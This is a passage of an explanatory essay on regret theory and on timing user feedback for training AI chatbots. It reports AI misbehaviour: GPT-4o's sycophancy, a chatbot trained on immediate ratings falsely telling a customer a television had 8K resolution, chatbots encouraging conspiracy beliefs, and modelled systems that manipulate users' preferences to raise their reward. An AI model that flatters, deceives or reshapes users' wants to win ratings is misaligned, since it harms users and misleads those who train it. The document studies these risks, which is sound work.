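The newest tests avoid most of these difficulties by asking for a single choice between options like A and B in the table above. In one task from *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025), one option pays 101, 53 and 0 in three equally likely states, and the other pays 0, 101 and 53 in the same states. Both options give the same chance of each amount, so the only reason to prefer one is how the outcomes line up across states. Somebody whose Q bends upward should always pick the first, which wins by 101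 in one state and loses by about 50 in the other two. Somebody whose Q bends downward should pick the second, which wins more often, and somebody whose Q is straight should be indifferent. Each option pays each amount in exactly one state, so event-splitting can't affect the result.

Loewenfeld and Zheng ran this test three times in China, with 592 people and 5,762 choices. Participants chose the option that regret theory predicts 48.1% of the time in a laboratory experiment with students, 45.1% in an online experiment with a broader group, and 39.0% in a second online experiment. The first figure is hard to distinguish from an even split, but the other two are clearly below it. On average, people slightly preferred the option that wins more often, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

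In the second online experiment, Loewenfeld and Zheng also made one option clearly better by adding the same small amount to all its payoffs. Participants chose the worse option 15.2% of the time when the better one won more often, and 27.1% of the time when the worse one won more often and regret theory favoured the better one. So a minority of people cared enough about winning more often to give up money for it.

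Some people could follow regret theory even if the average participant does not, so Loewenfeld and Zheng sorted the 467 participants in that experiment by their patterns of choice. Roughly half (49%) ignored how the outcomes lined up, and 13% seemed to choose at random. The option that won more often was strongly favoured by 17% and weakly favoured by 21%. No group behaved as regret theory predicts. When Loewenfeld and Zheng allowed for seven groups instead of four, one group did, but it contained only 1.4% of participants.

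Part of the effect comes from how the choice looks on the screen. Loewenfeld and Zheng tried a version in which both options always paid the same, but the columns put different amounts next to each other. Participants chose the option with one large apparent win 46.1% of the time. In another version, the columns looked identical, and participants had to work out from coloured labels which payoffs would occur together. The figure was then 43.3%. People seem to compare the amounts shown side by side, and some also make the effort to compare what would actually have happened.

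The results hold in more than one group of participants. Loewenfeld reports that only 26% of the choices made by 52 students at another Chinese university were for the option that regret theory favours. In an experiment in Toulouse with six states, 87% of participants chose a plainly better option when it also won more often, compared with 59% when it didn't.

People may prefer the option that wins more often because Q bends downward, so that each extra point of regret matters less than the one before. Or they may simply pick whichever option is more likely to come out ahead, however large the differences are. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, call this simpler rule probability dominance and registered a laboratory experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

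Either way, regret theory can no longer explain why people buy lottery tickets and insurance. If Q bends downward, the formula predicts that people turn down both. Loewenfeld concludes that regret theory is not a viable alternative to expected utility theory. That seems right for choices between simple bets with small stakes. The experiments' implications are less clear for choosing a job or a spouse, where the regret could be far larger and nobody can list the possible states of the world.

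The evidence is mostly reassuring for reward models. A single score can't represent circular preferences, but the circularity in these data is weak. In the experiment with the strongest effect, a model that scored both options equally would predict 50%, while the true figure was 39%.

### Rewarding whoever turned out to be right

People also compare the chosen option with the forgone one when they judge others' choices, and the effect is much stronger in those judgments. In an experiment in Loewenfeld's thesis, one person, the agent, chose between two lotteries for another, the principal. After seeing the choice and the result, the principal decided whether to pay the agent a bonus.

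Adding half a point to everything option A gives in the table makes A plainly better than B, because A then has the same odds as B plus the extra half point. But B still gives more in two of the three states, so a principal who pays a bonus only when the agent's choice beat the alternative will reward an agent who chose B twice as often as one who chose A.

When principals chose for themselves, they nearly always took the better lottery, but they tended to reward agents for choices that happened to turn out well. Some were therefore more likely to reward agents who chose the worse lottery. Loewenfeld estimates that most principals either judged entirely by the result or ignored it. Most agents foresaw how they would be judged but still chose the better lottery. More strategically minded agents tended to choose the worse lottery when they thought it would pay, but only if the experimenter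 had first asked them what they expected.

A chatbot would not learn this reluctance if its training rewarded it according to users' verdicts after the event. Suppose the woman in the job example learns how both jobs turned out and says only whether she made the right decision. Across many users, the chatbot would earn the most reward by recommending whichever option usually turns out better, even if that option is sometimes disastrous and otherwise only slightly better. In the formula, a yes-or-no verdict corresponds to a Q that gives every win the same weight, whatever its size.

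### Knowing what one missed

So far, everyone in the examples has learned how the rejected option would have turned out. In life, whether people learn this often depends on what they choose. The woman in the job example may never find out what the new job is like unless she takes it. Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) considers cases in which the outcome of the rejected option remains unknown, as well as people who would pay a premium to avoid regret.

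Suppose a person can take 5 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing, and regret lowers the value of her outcome by half of any shortfall she learns about. If she tosses the coin and loses, she ends up with −2.5, because she knows she could have had 5. The gamble is therefore worth (10 − 2.5)/2 = 3.75 on average. If she takes the 5 and sees the coin tossed anyway, she ends up with 2.5 when it lands on the winning side and 5 when it doesn't, which also averages 3.75. The two options are equally good when she will see the coin either way. But if the coin is tossed only when she gambles, taking the 5 is worth the full 5, and she prefers it because she won't learn whether she would have won.

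Q is a straight line in this example, so the same person would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Evidence against an upward bend in Q therefore doesn't count against the claim that people avoid finding out what they missed. Loewenfeld and Zheng make this point about their own results.

Earlier studies had found that people who anticipate regret become more cautious. Zeelenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of Regret Aversion*, suspected that this was because people who choose the safe option usually don't find out whether the risky one would have turned out better. They offered participants a choice between a riskier and a safer gamble, and varied which gamble's result participants would learn whatever they chose. Participants tended to favour that gamble, even when it was the riskier one, which suggests that they were avoiding regret more than risk.

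Inman and Zeelenberg found the same among consumers. More of them chose a risky product when they expected to hear how it performed whichever product they chose, and fewer chose it when they expected to hear how the less risky one performed. The effect was larger when switching products later would cost more, which makes sense if regret bothers people more when a choice is hard to undo.

*Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997) extends the finding to investments and the ultimatum game. People chose differently, and sometimes took more risk, when they expected to learn about the forgone outcome.

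The Dutch Postcode Lottery creates this situation on a national scale. The winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can still discover that they would have won. In the State Lottery, somebody without a ticket has no number to check. Zeelenberg and Pieters compared the two in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (2004) and found that the regret people expected from not playing helped explain whether they intended to play the postcode lottery, but not the State Lottery. This supports the laboratory work with evidence from a real decision. However, the two lotteries differ in other ways, and people who like a lottery may say they would regret missing it.

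More recently, Loewenfeld and Zheng ran two experiments in which they told participants the result immediately after some choices and not after others. This made almost no difference. In the laboratory, participants chose the option that regret theory favours 47.8% of the time with immediate results and 48.4% without. Online, the figures were 44.8% and 45.4%. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because participants learned the results of both options or neither, so they couldn't avoid bad news by choosing one over the other. They also all found out at the end what had happened in the round that counted for payment. The experiments therefore show that delaying the news by a few minutes hardly matters for such bets, but not that people don't care whether they find out at all.

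### When people expect to be asked

In its follow-up, the chatbot company asks the woman a question and normally tells her nothing about the job she turned down. So the feedback experiments apply directly only if the company also sends information, such as how other people who took similar jobs are doing. If she knows she will get such a message whatever she does, staying no longer protects her from finding out, and she should be somewhat more willing to leave.

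A bare question could still influence her by making her think about regret before she decides. *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality* describes five experiments in which the researchers drew some participants' attention to regret. Those participants took longer to decide in all five experiments and gathered more information first in three. An expected follow-up might therefore lead to better decisions, but the company's data would then come from people who decide more carefully than other users.

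Anticipating regret may also push people towards a particular choice. According to *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment*, people put more into a failing course of action when they expect they might regret pulling out. This effect appeared in four studies, in addition to the effect of feeling responsible for the original decision. A woman who has spent six years working towards a promotion that hasn't come might stay in her job for this reason, and a message promising to ask whether she regrets leaving could make her more likely to stay.

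The replication record here is thin. FORRT's *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* lists one attempt to replicate a 2013 study of how drawing attention to regret affects choice, and describes the outcome as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Barry Staw's 1976 study, the classic work on personal responsibility in escalation of commitment. It is reasonable to expect follow-ups to have some effect on decisions, but it would be unwise to estimate its size.

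People may also carry regret from one decision into the next. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers in which an earlier product decision had gone wrong. Persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early had distinct effects on how they handled the next project. The researchers class persisting as the error of commission and abandoning as the error of omission. These labels are reversed in the story of the two investors, because the man who stays does nothing.

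### No clock and no term for action

Regret theory can't produce either of the patterns of regret best known in psychology, because its formula contains only probabilities and the values of outcomes. The two investors, Paul and George, missed out on the same amount, so R is the same for both and the theory predicts equal regret. Most readers, however, expected George, who switched, to feel more.

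The formula also leaves out time. R stands for the regret that follows an outcome, whether it comes the next morning or at the age of seventy. An economist could add a multiplier that makes regret over actions count for more at first and lets the difference shrink over the years. That would describe the temporal pattern without explaining it, and the economist would still have to decide which moment people have in mind when they choose. Someone who dreads next week's regret would be more reluctant to leave her job than someone who tries to imagine her whole life. If the company tells her that it will follow up in ten years, she may think more about the distant regret. This is a guess, because the feedback experiments either varied whether people would learn what they had missed or delayed the news by only minutes.

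The theory also treats each choice as a one-off, but many real decisions recur. Philipp Strack and Paul Viefers, in *Too Proud to Stop* (2021), studied people who receive a series of offers and must decide when to accept one. In their model, people feel regret when they accept less than the best offer they have already turned down. Suppose a woman rejects a salary of 60, hoping for better, and is then offered 50. If she felt no regret, she would accept unless she expected to do better by waiting. But accepting 50 means admitting that she should have taken the 60, so regret may lead her to keep waiting for an offer that matches it. Many participants in their laboratory experiment were reluctant to stop below the best offer they had seen.

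When the theory includes a sequence of choices, people therefore compare what they chose with options that are already gone as well as those they reject today, while the basic theory includes only the latter. A sequence also lets people learn from their regrets, as the ultimatum-game players did when they lowered their offers. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Regret sensitivity and repeated decision making*, registered an experiment on whether people become more or less sensitive to regret after repeated choices with feedback. The answer matters for a company that sends the same user repeated follow-ups, because each question might change how she makes her next decision.

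## How delayed reports of regret are used to train and judge AI systems

Companies and researchers already ask people to judge AI advice, from a few seconds to about a year after they receive it. Most judgments used in training come within seconds. Later ones are mostly used in research papers, and few of them concern regret. When researchers do record regret, it is nearly always over something the person did.

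### A click under the answer

The quickest way for users to judge a chatbot's answer is to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under it. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

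OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Those users were judging the answers rather than their consequences.

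This episode is weaker evidence against quick ratings than it may seem. Several changes went out together, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI also noticed the problem within about two days, long before most users' decisions could have turned out well or badly.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, OpenAI added that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". These promises are vague. Long-term satisfaction could mean the answers to a survey a year later or the number of users who keep coming back. Someone who regrets taking ChatGPT's advice might come back anyway.

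### Showing raters the outcome first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to collect ratings made in hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that prediction, so a chatbot can get better ratings by making people too optimistic. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result, and the rater sees this before judging. The chatbot's words can still affect what the user chooses, but not how that choice turns out in the simulation, so exaggeration raises its ratings much less.

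Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the truth. In their model, each later moment gives the user some reward between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and each moment counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the rater sees N steps beyond the first moment, what she hasn't seen can change the difference in value between two answers by at most

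γᴺ⁺¹(M − m)/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 if she sees only the first moment, about 3.1 if she sees ten more steps, and about 0.05 if she sees fifty. As in the standard reward model, the log-odds of her choice are proportional to the difference in value, so as she sees more, her labels approach those of someone who has seen everything. The proof assumes that what the user wants never changes and that waiting only adds information. Both assumptions are doubtful over months or years, when old fears fade and forgone options can come to look better than they were.

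The experiments used chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, and only the chatbot knows what the three available products can do. Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two shops had given better service, so the training labels came from an AI model rather than from people. Separately, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same shop as the larger model.

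The researchers measured how well customers really did with a score they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Anyone else scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. In one scenario, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. Two have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while the third costs $1,010 and has no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, the $1,860 set 0.77, and the $1,010 set −1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the simulated customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

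As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but a true utility of −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight gave a rating of only 0.41 but a true utility of 0.18. Hindsight still helped when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately, giving a true utility of 0.12.

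Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States, each of whom made one shopping decision. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before buying something or leaving, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the product or return it. The researchers counted a return as regret.

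| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before buyers learned the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that asked only for the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good, but the second rating fell by more than a point for one and hardly changed for the other. This is strong evidence that, at least in a simple shop, people judge advice better once they know a relevant fact about how it turned out.

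It is weaker evidence about regret, because returning a television after the chatbot was wrong about it may express disappointment more than regret, since the buyer did nothing foolish. More importantly, only buyers could report regret, because people who left without buying learned nothing new and had nothing to return. Those people scored zero.

If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no television in the shop has 8K resolution and she leaves, she scores 0 when she could have scored 1. Her regret in the decision theorist's sense is 1, but she feels none because she never finds out. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have an average true utility of 0, which is better than the −0.16 of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings but worse than the chatbot trained with hindsight. It would still rank best of the three by returns, because nobody would have bought anything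 to return.

Buyers also learn nothing about the products they didn't buy, and Liang and colleagues describe a case in which this misled the training. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 machine, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought it, got the racks and had no reason to regret the purchase, but true utility was only 0.81. When the researchers let the rater see the facts about every option, satisfaction and true utility matched more closely, but raters can seldom see all those facts outside a simulation.

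Participants also got the hindsight within a single session, which the median participant finished in under five minutes, and nobody had to live with the television. The results therefore show how learning a fact affects a verdict, but not the effect of time passing.

### Regret that users voice in the chat

Researchers can also look for regret that people express without being asked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

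The researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. It was harder to tell whether this harm had happened, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. For actions, the researchers relied mainly on signs of regret. Typically, a user sent a romantic interest, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said something like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me".

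Sharma and colleagues found harmful actions of this kind in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They think the true figure is probably higher, because they could see only what users wrote in the same conversation. Someone who follows Claude's advice and regrets it a month later has little reason to reopen the old chat and say so.

That problem is worse for regret over inactions. Somebody who sends a bad message may get an angry reply within the hour, while the chat is still open. If Claude talks a woman out of applying for a job, nothing happens to send her back to the conversation. Any regret will probably come much later, and she will have no action to point to. The regrets in this study are mostly quick and about things people did, which resembles the short-term half of the temporal pattern. But the method would find mostly such regrets even if people regretted their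 inactions just as often.

Regret is also a poor sign of harm when people don't realise they have made a mistake. The researchers found that users had come to believe something false in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement, and had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of them kept their false beliefs and expressed no regret. A next-day follow-up that asked only about regret would have missed them.

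To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least a moderate risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. But the share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't their own.

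Approval for regretted actions is low partly because the researchers identified those conversations largely by users' complaints, and people who complain tend to click thumbs-down. The high approval for false beliefs is more informative, because nothing in the method required it. All the ratings come from users who chose to give them, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so they can't show whether users would have preferred a more careful answer.

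Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass on this approval. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of harmful answers among those picked.

### Asking again after days or weeks

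Other researchers collect later ratings from the same people. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), users rated an AI model's answers straight away and were invited to rate them again about two days later. They gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, after 44 hours on average. Some changed their ratings because they had tried the advice and seen what happened. Others did so because a later conversation, a message from a colleague or something they had read reminded them of the answer and made them reconsider it. A changed rating therefore doesn't always mean that the person has learned how the advice turned out.

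In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days, and asked how much they regretted the information they shared and the decisions they made during the study. Some of the chatbots used personal information from a survey or earlier conversations, and others did not. People with a personalised chatbot reported slightly more regret, but the differences (0.13 and 0.08 standard deviations) were small enough to be due to chance.

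Five days is too short to measure regret over most decisions about relationships. On the last day, participants planned a difficult conversation they needed to have with somebody, and then filled in the final survey. The survey therefore came too early to measure whether they regretted having the conversation or putting it off for another year.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whose title gives the main result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. After 20-minute conversations with an AI system, people reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. Asking who followed the advice separates those people from the rest, but researchers would also have to ask the rest how they feel about having ignored it.

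A longer trial more closely resembles the GPT-4o case. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks, and answered questions after each session, each week and at the end. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

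The harm was modest, and users did not hold it against the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The three-week trial's main outcomes were feelings, intentions and where people would turn for advice, not regret. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how strongly people intended to follow the advice, so they could have gone back to the people most likely to regret an inaction, those who intended to act but never did.

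### A month and a year later

A chatbot's measured benefit can depend on when researchers follow up. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a study of 254 adults whose relationships had ended. Some had one conversation with a chatbot that helped them question their beliefs about the break-up, and the others only filled in surveys. Among people who answered a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group. About five weeks after the conversation, the figures were 9.8 and 7.3. The chatbot's advantage had shrunk from 5.6 points to 2.6, mostly because distress had kept falling in the survey group.

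The researchers had also recorded who ended each relationship. If they had asked about regret, they could have compared people who left with people who were left, or who had let things drift. But they measured distress, which doesn't show what a person wishes they had done differently.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Users who stayed heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being and spend less time with other people in person. This is a correlation, and loneliness might cause the heavy use. Even if the chatbots did cause the harm, a well-being score wouldn't distinguish users who regret the hours they spent chatting from users who regret not calling friends.

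Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. They might have the most to say about regret, but a follow-up question asked inside the app would never reach them.

### The missing regrets

| Source | Longest delay | What the researchers recorded | Could regret over an inaction show up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, study with people | A few minutes | Ratings and returned purchases | No, because only buyers could return anything |
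| Sharma and colleagues | The same conversation | Regret that users voiced, mostly over messages they had sent | Rarely |
| *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* | About two days | New ratings of old answers | Only as a changed rating |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Regret over sharing information or over decisions | Possibly, if people count not acting as a decision |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Feelings, intentions and satisfaction with social life | No |
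| Menzel and colleagues | About five weeks | Distress | Only as distress |

None of the measures in the table separately tracks whether people who ignored the advice wish they had taken it. This omission matters even at short delays, because many visitors to the Chicago museum were more troubled by a recent inaction than by a recent action.

Suppose 100 women ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs. Fifty leave and fifty stay, and 15 in each group come to regret it. If the company running the chatbot records only regretted actions, it will count 15 regrets, all among the women who left. Leaving will seem to carry a 30% risk of regret and staying none. A chatbot trained to keep that count low will learn to tell everybody to stay. If all 100 stay and 30% regret it, the company will record no regrets, even though 30 women wish they had left.

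## What the date of a follow-up does to the preferences an AI system learns

The company could avoid that mistake by also asking the women who stayed, but it would still have to choose when to ask. Over time, a woman who left learns what the new job is like, and she may also feel differently about the decision because it is further in the past. If the company asks her only once, after ten years, her answer reflects both changes.

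Some researchers want developers to wait longer before collecting ratings. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise the reliance on immediate ratings and argue that what users like in the moment can be bad for them over time. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive when they started using AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a similar criticism and calls for preference data that cover longer periods. A rating given within seconds does miss most of the consequences, but one given years later isn't necessarily accurate.

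### Are later verdicts truer?

The argument for trusting the later verdict goes roughly like this:

1. Advice is good if it leads to what the person herself wants.
2. On the day she gets the advice, she can only guess where it will lead. Later, she knows.
3. What she wants, and how she feels about having acted or not acted, stays the same in the meantime.
4. So if her two verdicts differ, it is because she has learned something, and the later verdict is closer to the truth.

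The first premise is easy to accept, except that good advice can turn out badly by chance, so a late verdict is better evidence about the outcome than about the advice. Some of that luck averages out over many users.

The second premise is only half true. Six months after leaving a job, a woman knows what the new one is like, but she still has to imagine how staying would have gone. She may also have forgotten what she asked the chatbot and what it answered. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, people rated a chatbot's answers again about two days later. They first had to reconstruct the exchange, which one participant found hard after a long back-and-forth.

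The third premise is the weakest. The proof by Liang and colleagues relies on it, which is reasonable for an experiment lasting about five minutes but much less so over ten years.

In the online replication of the 1994 studies, most people who read the stories expected the character who changed course to feel more regret in the short term, but the one who stayed put to feel more in the long run. Readers had the same facts for both questions, so new information about the outcome can't explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence against that explanation, but the readers were predicting other people's feelings. The museum visitors reported their own, but those who looked back over their lives were judging different events from those who looked back over a few days, and may have learned a lot about those events since.

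Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* changed their verdicts both because they learned more about an answer and because their standards changed. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy in an email to colleagues, and revised her rating after a colleague told her that the policy had been repealed. The follow-ups themselves changed another participant's standards, because the researchers' questions kept drawing her attention to flattering answers and made her warier of them in general.

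In a study of eight people, participants rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust ratings changed for 40 of the conversations, and 32 of those ratings went down. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant overall change, and only narrowly (p = .045). The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants' judgement had improved, their expectations had changed, or they were showing hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious all along once one knows it.

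Denton and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt the third premise. Their list of long-term risks includes users unconsciously adopting an AI system's beliefs and losing trust in their own judgement. If that happens, the system has influenced the person who judges it in the ten-year follow-up.

### When the advice changes the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models mathematically what happens when people's preferences change. Reinforcement learning normally scores everything a system does with one fixed reward function. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and lets the system's actions change that state. If no single behaviour is best under every reachable state's reward function, the developer has to decide which state's preferences count.

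In one of their examples, Bob would hate to be shown conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him the first time scores −100 because he still has his original preferences. After that he is converted, and each further showing scores +100.

If the developer scores each moment by how Bob feels at that moment, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps the system does best by converting him. If the developer uses only Bob's final state of mind, a single showing is enough to make converting him worthwhile, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives his verdict.

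Carroll and colleagues call this second rule the final-reward objective, and it closely resembles relying on a ten-year follow-up. It is appealing because people's wants and judgements generally become more refined over time, but it ignores everything the person thought earlier. Suppose a woman wants a new career, and over several years the chatbot persuades her that she never really cared about one. She may then sincerely report that staying was right, and the company would count the advice as good.

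Quick ratings can also reflect the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that raters of language models usually judge an answer after reading it, so the system has already had a chance to influence them. Flattery, for example, can affect a rating within a minute.

Using the person's original preferences instead can be just as bad. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. A system that follows his original wishes encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although all his later judgments of that life are negative. If the chatbot company used only what the woman wanted on the first day, it would reward the chatbot for urging her to stay in a new job she had come to hate.

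A longer delay before the follow-up can make harmful influence more or less rewarding. It gives a system more time to change what somebody wants, but it also gives the harm more time to lower the system's score. Clickbait, for example, earns an immediate click but then makes users trust the service less, so a system that optimises for one step at a time keeps serving it, while one that optimises over a longer period avoids it.

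Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows only behaviour that the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. Doing nothing always passes this test, and is sometimes the only option that does. That is fine in Bob's case, but a chatbot that advises on jobs would have to keep quiet whenever the woman would judge its advice differently if she left than if she stayed, which must happen often.

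Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Their framework is limited for studying follow-ups because it defines a state of mind broadly enough to include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Learning that an employer has gone bankrupt and no longer feeling nervous both count as changes of state, but only the first gives the company information about the outcome.

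### A charge on actions

To see what distance alone can do, suppose the woman learns nothing new while the company waits. Let A be the advantage of acting over not acting by her own standards, which don't change. Let c(d) be a charge on actions, meaning the extra regret people feel about having acted when acting and not acting turn out equally well. It depends on the delay, d. The advantage of acting that the reward model learns from labels collected after that delay is

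L(d) = A − c(d).

All three are log-odds, the scale reward models use for preferences. For example, if A is 0.2 and there is no charge, about 55 out of 100 labels would favour acting.

Among the museum visitors whose answers Richardson and Gilovich analysed, the log-odds of being more troubled by the action were 0.32 for the last few days and 0.05 for a lifetime. As an illustration, suppose these are the charges and A is 0.2. Labels collected within days then give a learned advantage of 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12. About 47 out of 100 labels favour acting, so the reward model gives a higher score to the advice not to act. If the decision and the woman's standards stay the same but the labels are collected at the end of a long life, the learned advantage is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. About 54 out of 100 labels then favour acting, and the reward model gives a higher score to the advice to act.

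Training can magnify the small difference between 47 and 54, because the developer trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, not to give each piece of advice as often as people prefer it. With enough training and no constraint to prevent it, the chatbot would tell nearly everyone in the woman's position to stay if it learned from the early labels, and to leave if it learned from the late ones.

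Mixing the dates doesn't solve this. If half of the labels are early and half are late, about 50.4% favour acting, so the two kinds of advice score almost the same. The result then depends on how many people answer each follow-up. If people stop answering over the years, the early labels outnumber the late ones and the chatbot leans towards staying, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

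With the museum's numbers, the date changes the preferred advice only if A is between 0.05 and 0.32. Without a charge, between 51 and 58 out of 100 labels would then favour acting, so the date affects only close decisions. If leaving is clearly better or clearly worse for the woman, she gets the same advice whichever labels the company uses.

The date would matter far more if the original 1994 figures were right. The lifetime answers from Ithaca give a charge of −1.69, and a negative charge is a bonus for acting. With A at 0.2, the learned advantage would be 1.89, and about 87 out of 100 labels would favour acting. Even if A were −1.5, so that only about 18 out of 100 labels would favour acting without the bonus, the reward model would still score the advice to act higher. The larger studies don't support a shift of this size, so a company that relied on the 1994 result would worry about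 the wrong thing or might overcorrect.

These calculations show how the mechanism works but don't estimate the bias in any real system, because the shares are about people's biggest regrets. Each visitor compared the worst thing they had done with the worst thing they had failed to do, which were usually two unrelated events. The definition of the charge instead requires comparing acting and not acting in the same situation with equally bad results. If the worst thing people did in the last few days really was a bigger mistake than the worst thing they failed to do, part of the 0.32 is an accurate judgement rather than a charge.

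The extra regret that people feel over actions probably also varies between decisions. The experiments about football coaches suggest that people can regret inaction more than action when they had a good reason to act, such as a recent defeat. A woman who stays in a failing company may regret staying more than she would have regretted leaving, even the next day.

In practice, the woman also learns things as time passes. Let A₀ be how large the advantage of acting seemed to her on the first day, and K(d) be how much her estimate has changed because of what she has found out since. Then

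L(d) = A₀ + K(d) − c(d).

Suppose the learned advantage rises from −0.12 after a few days to 0.15 after many years. The charge may have fallen by 0.27, or the woman may have discovered that acting was 0.27 better than she thought. The labels would be identical either way, so a company that sees only her verdicts can't tell which happened. If she discovered that acting was better, the company should use the new labels. If the charge fell, neither set is quite right, though the later one is closer.

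### Whom the company asks

The effect of waiting also depends on who receives the follow-up and how the company words it.

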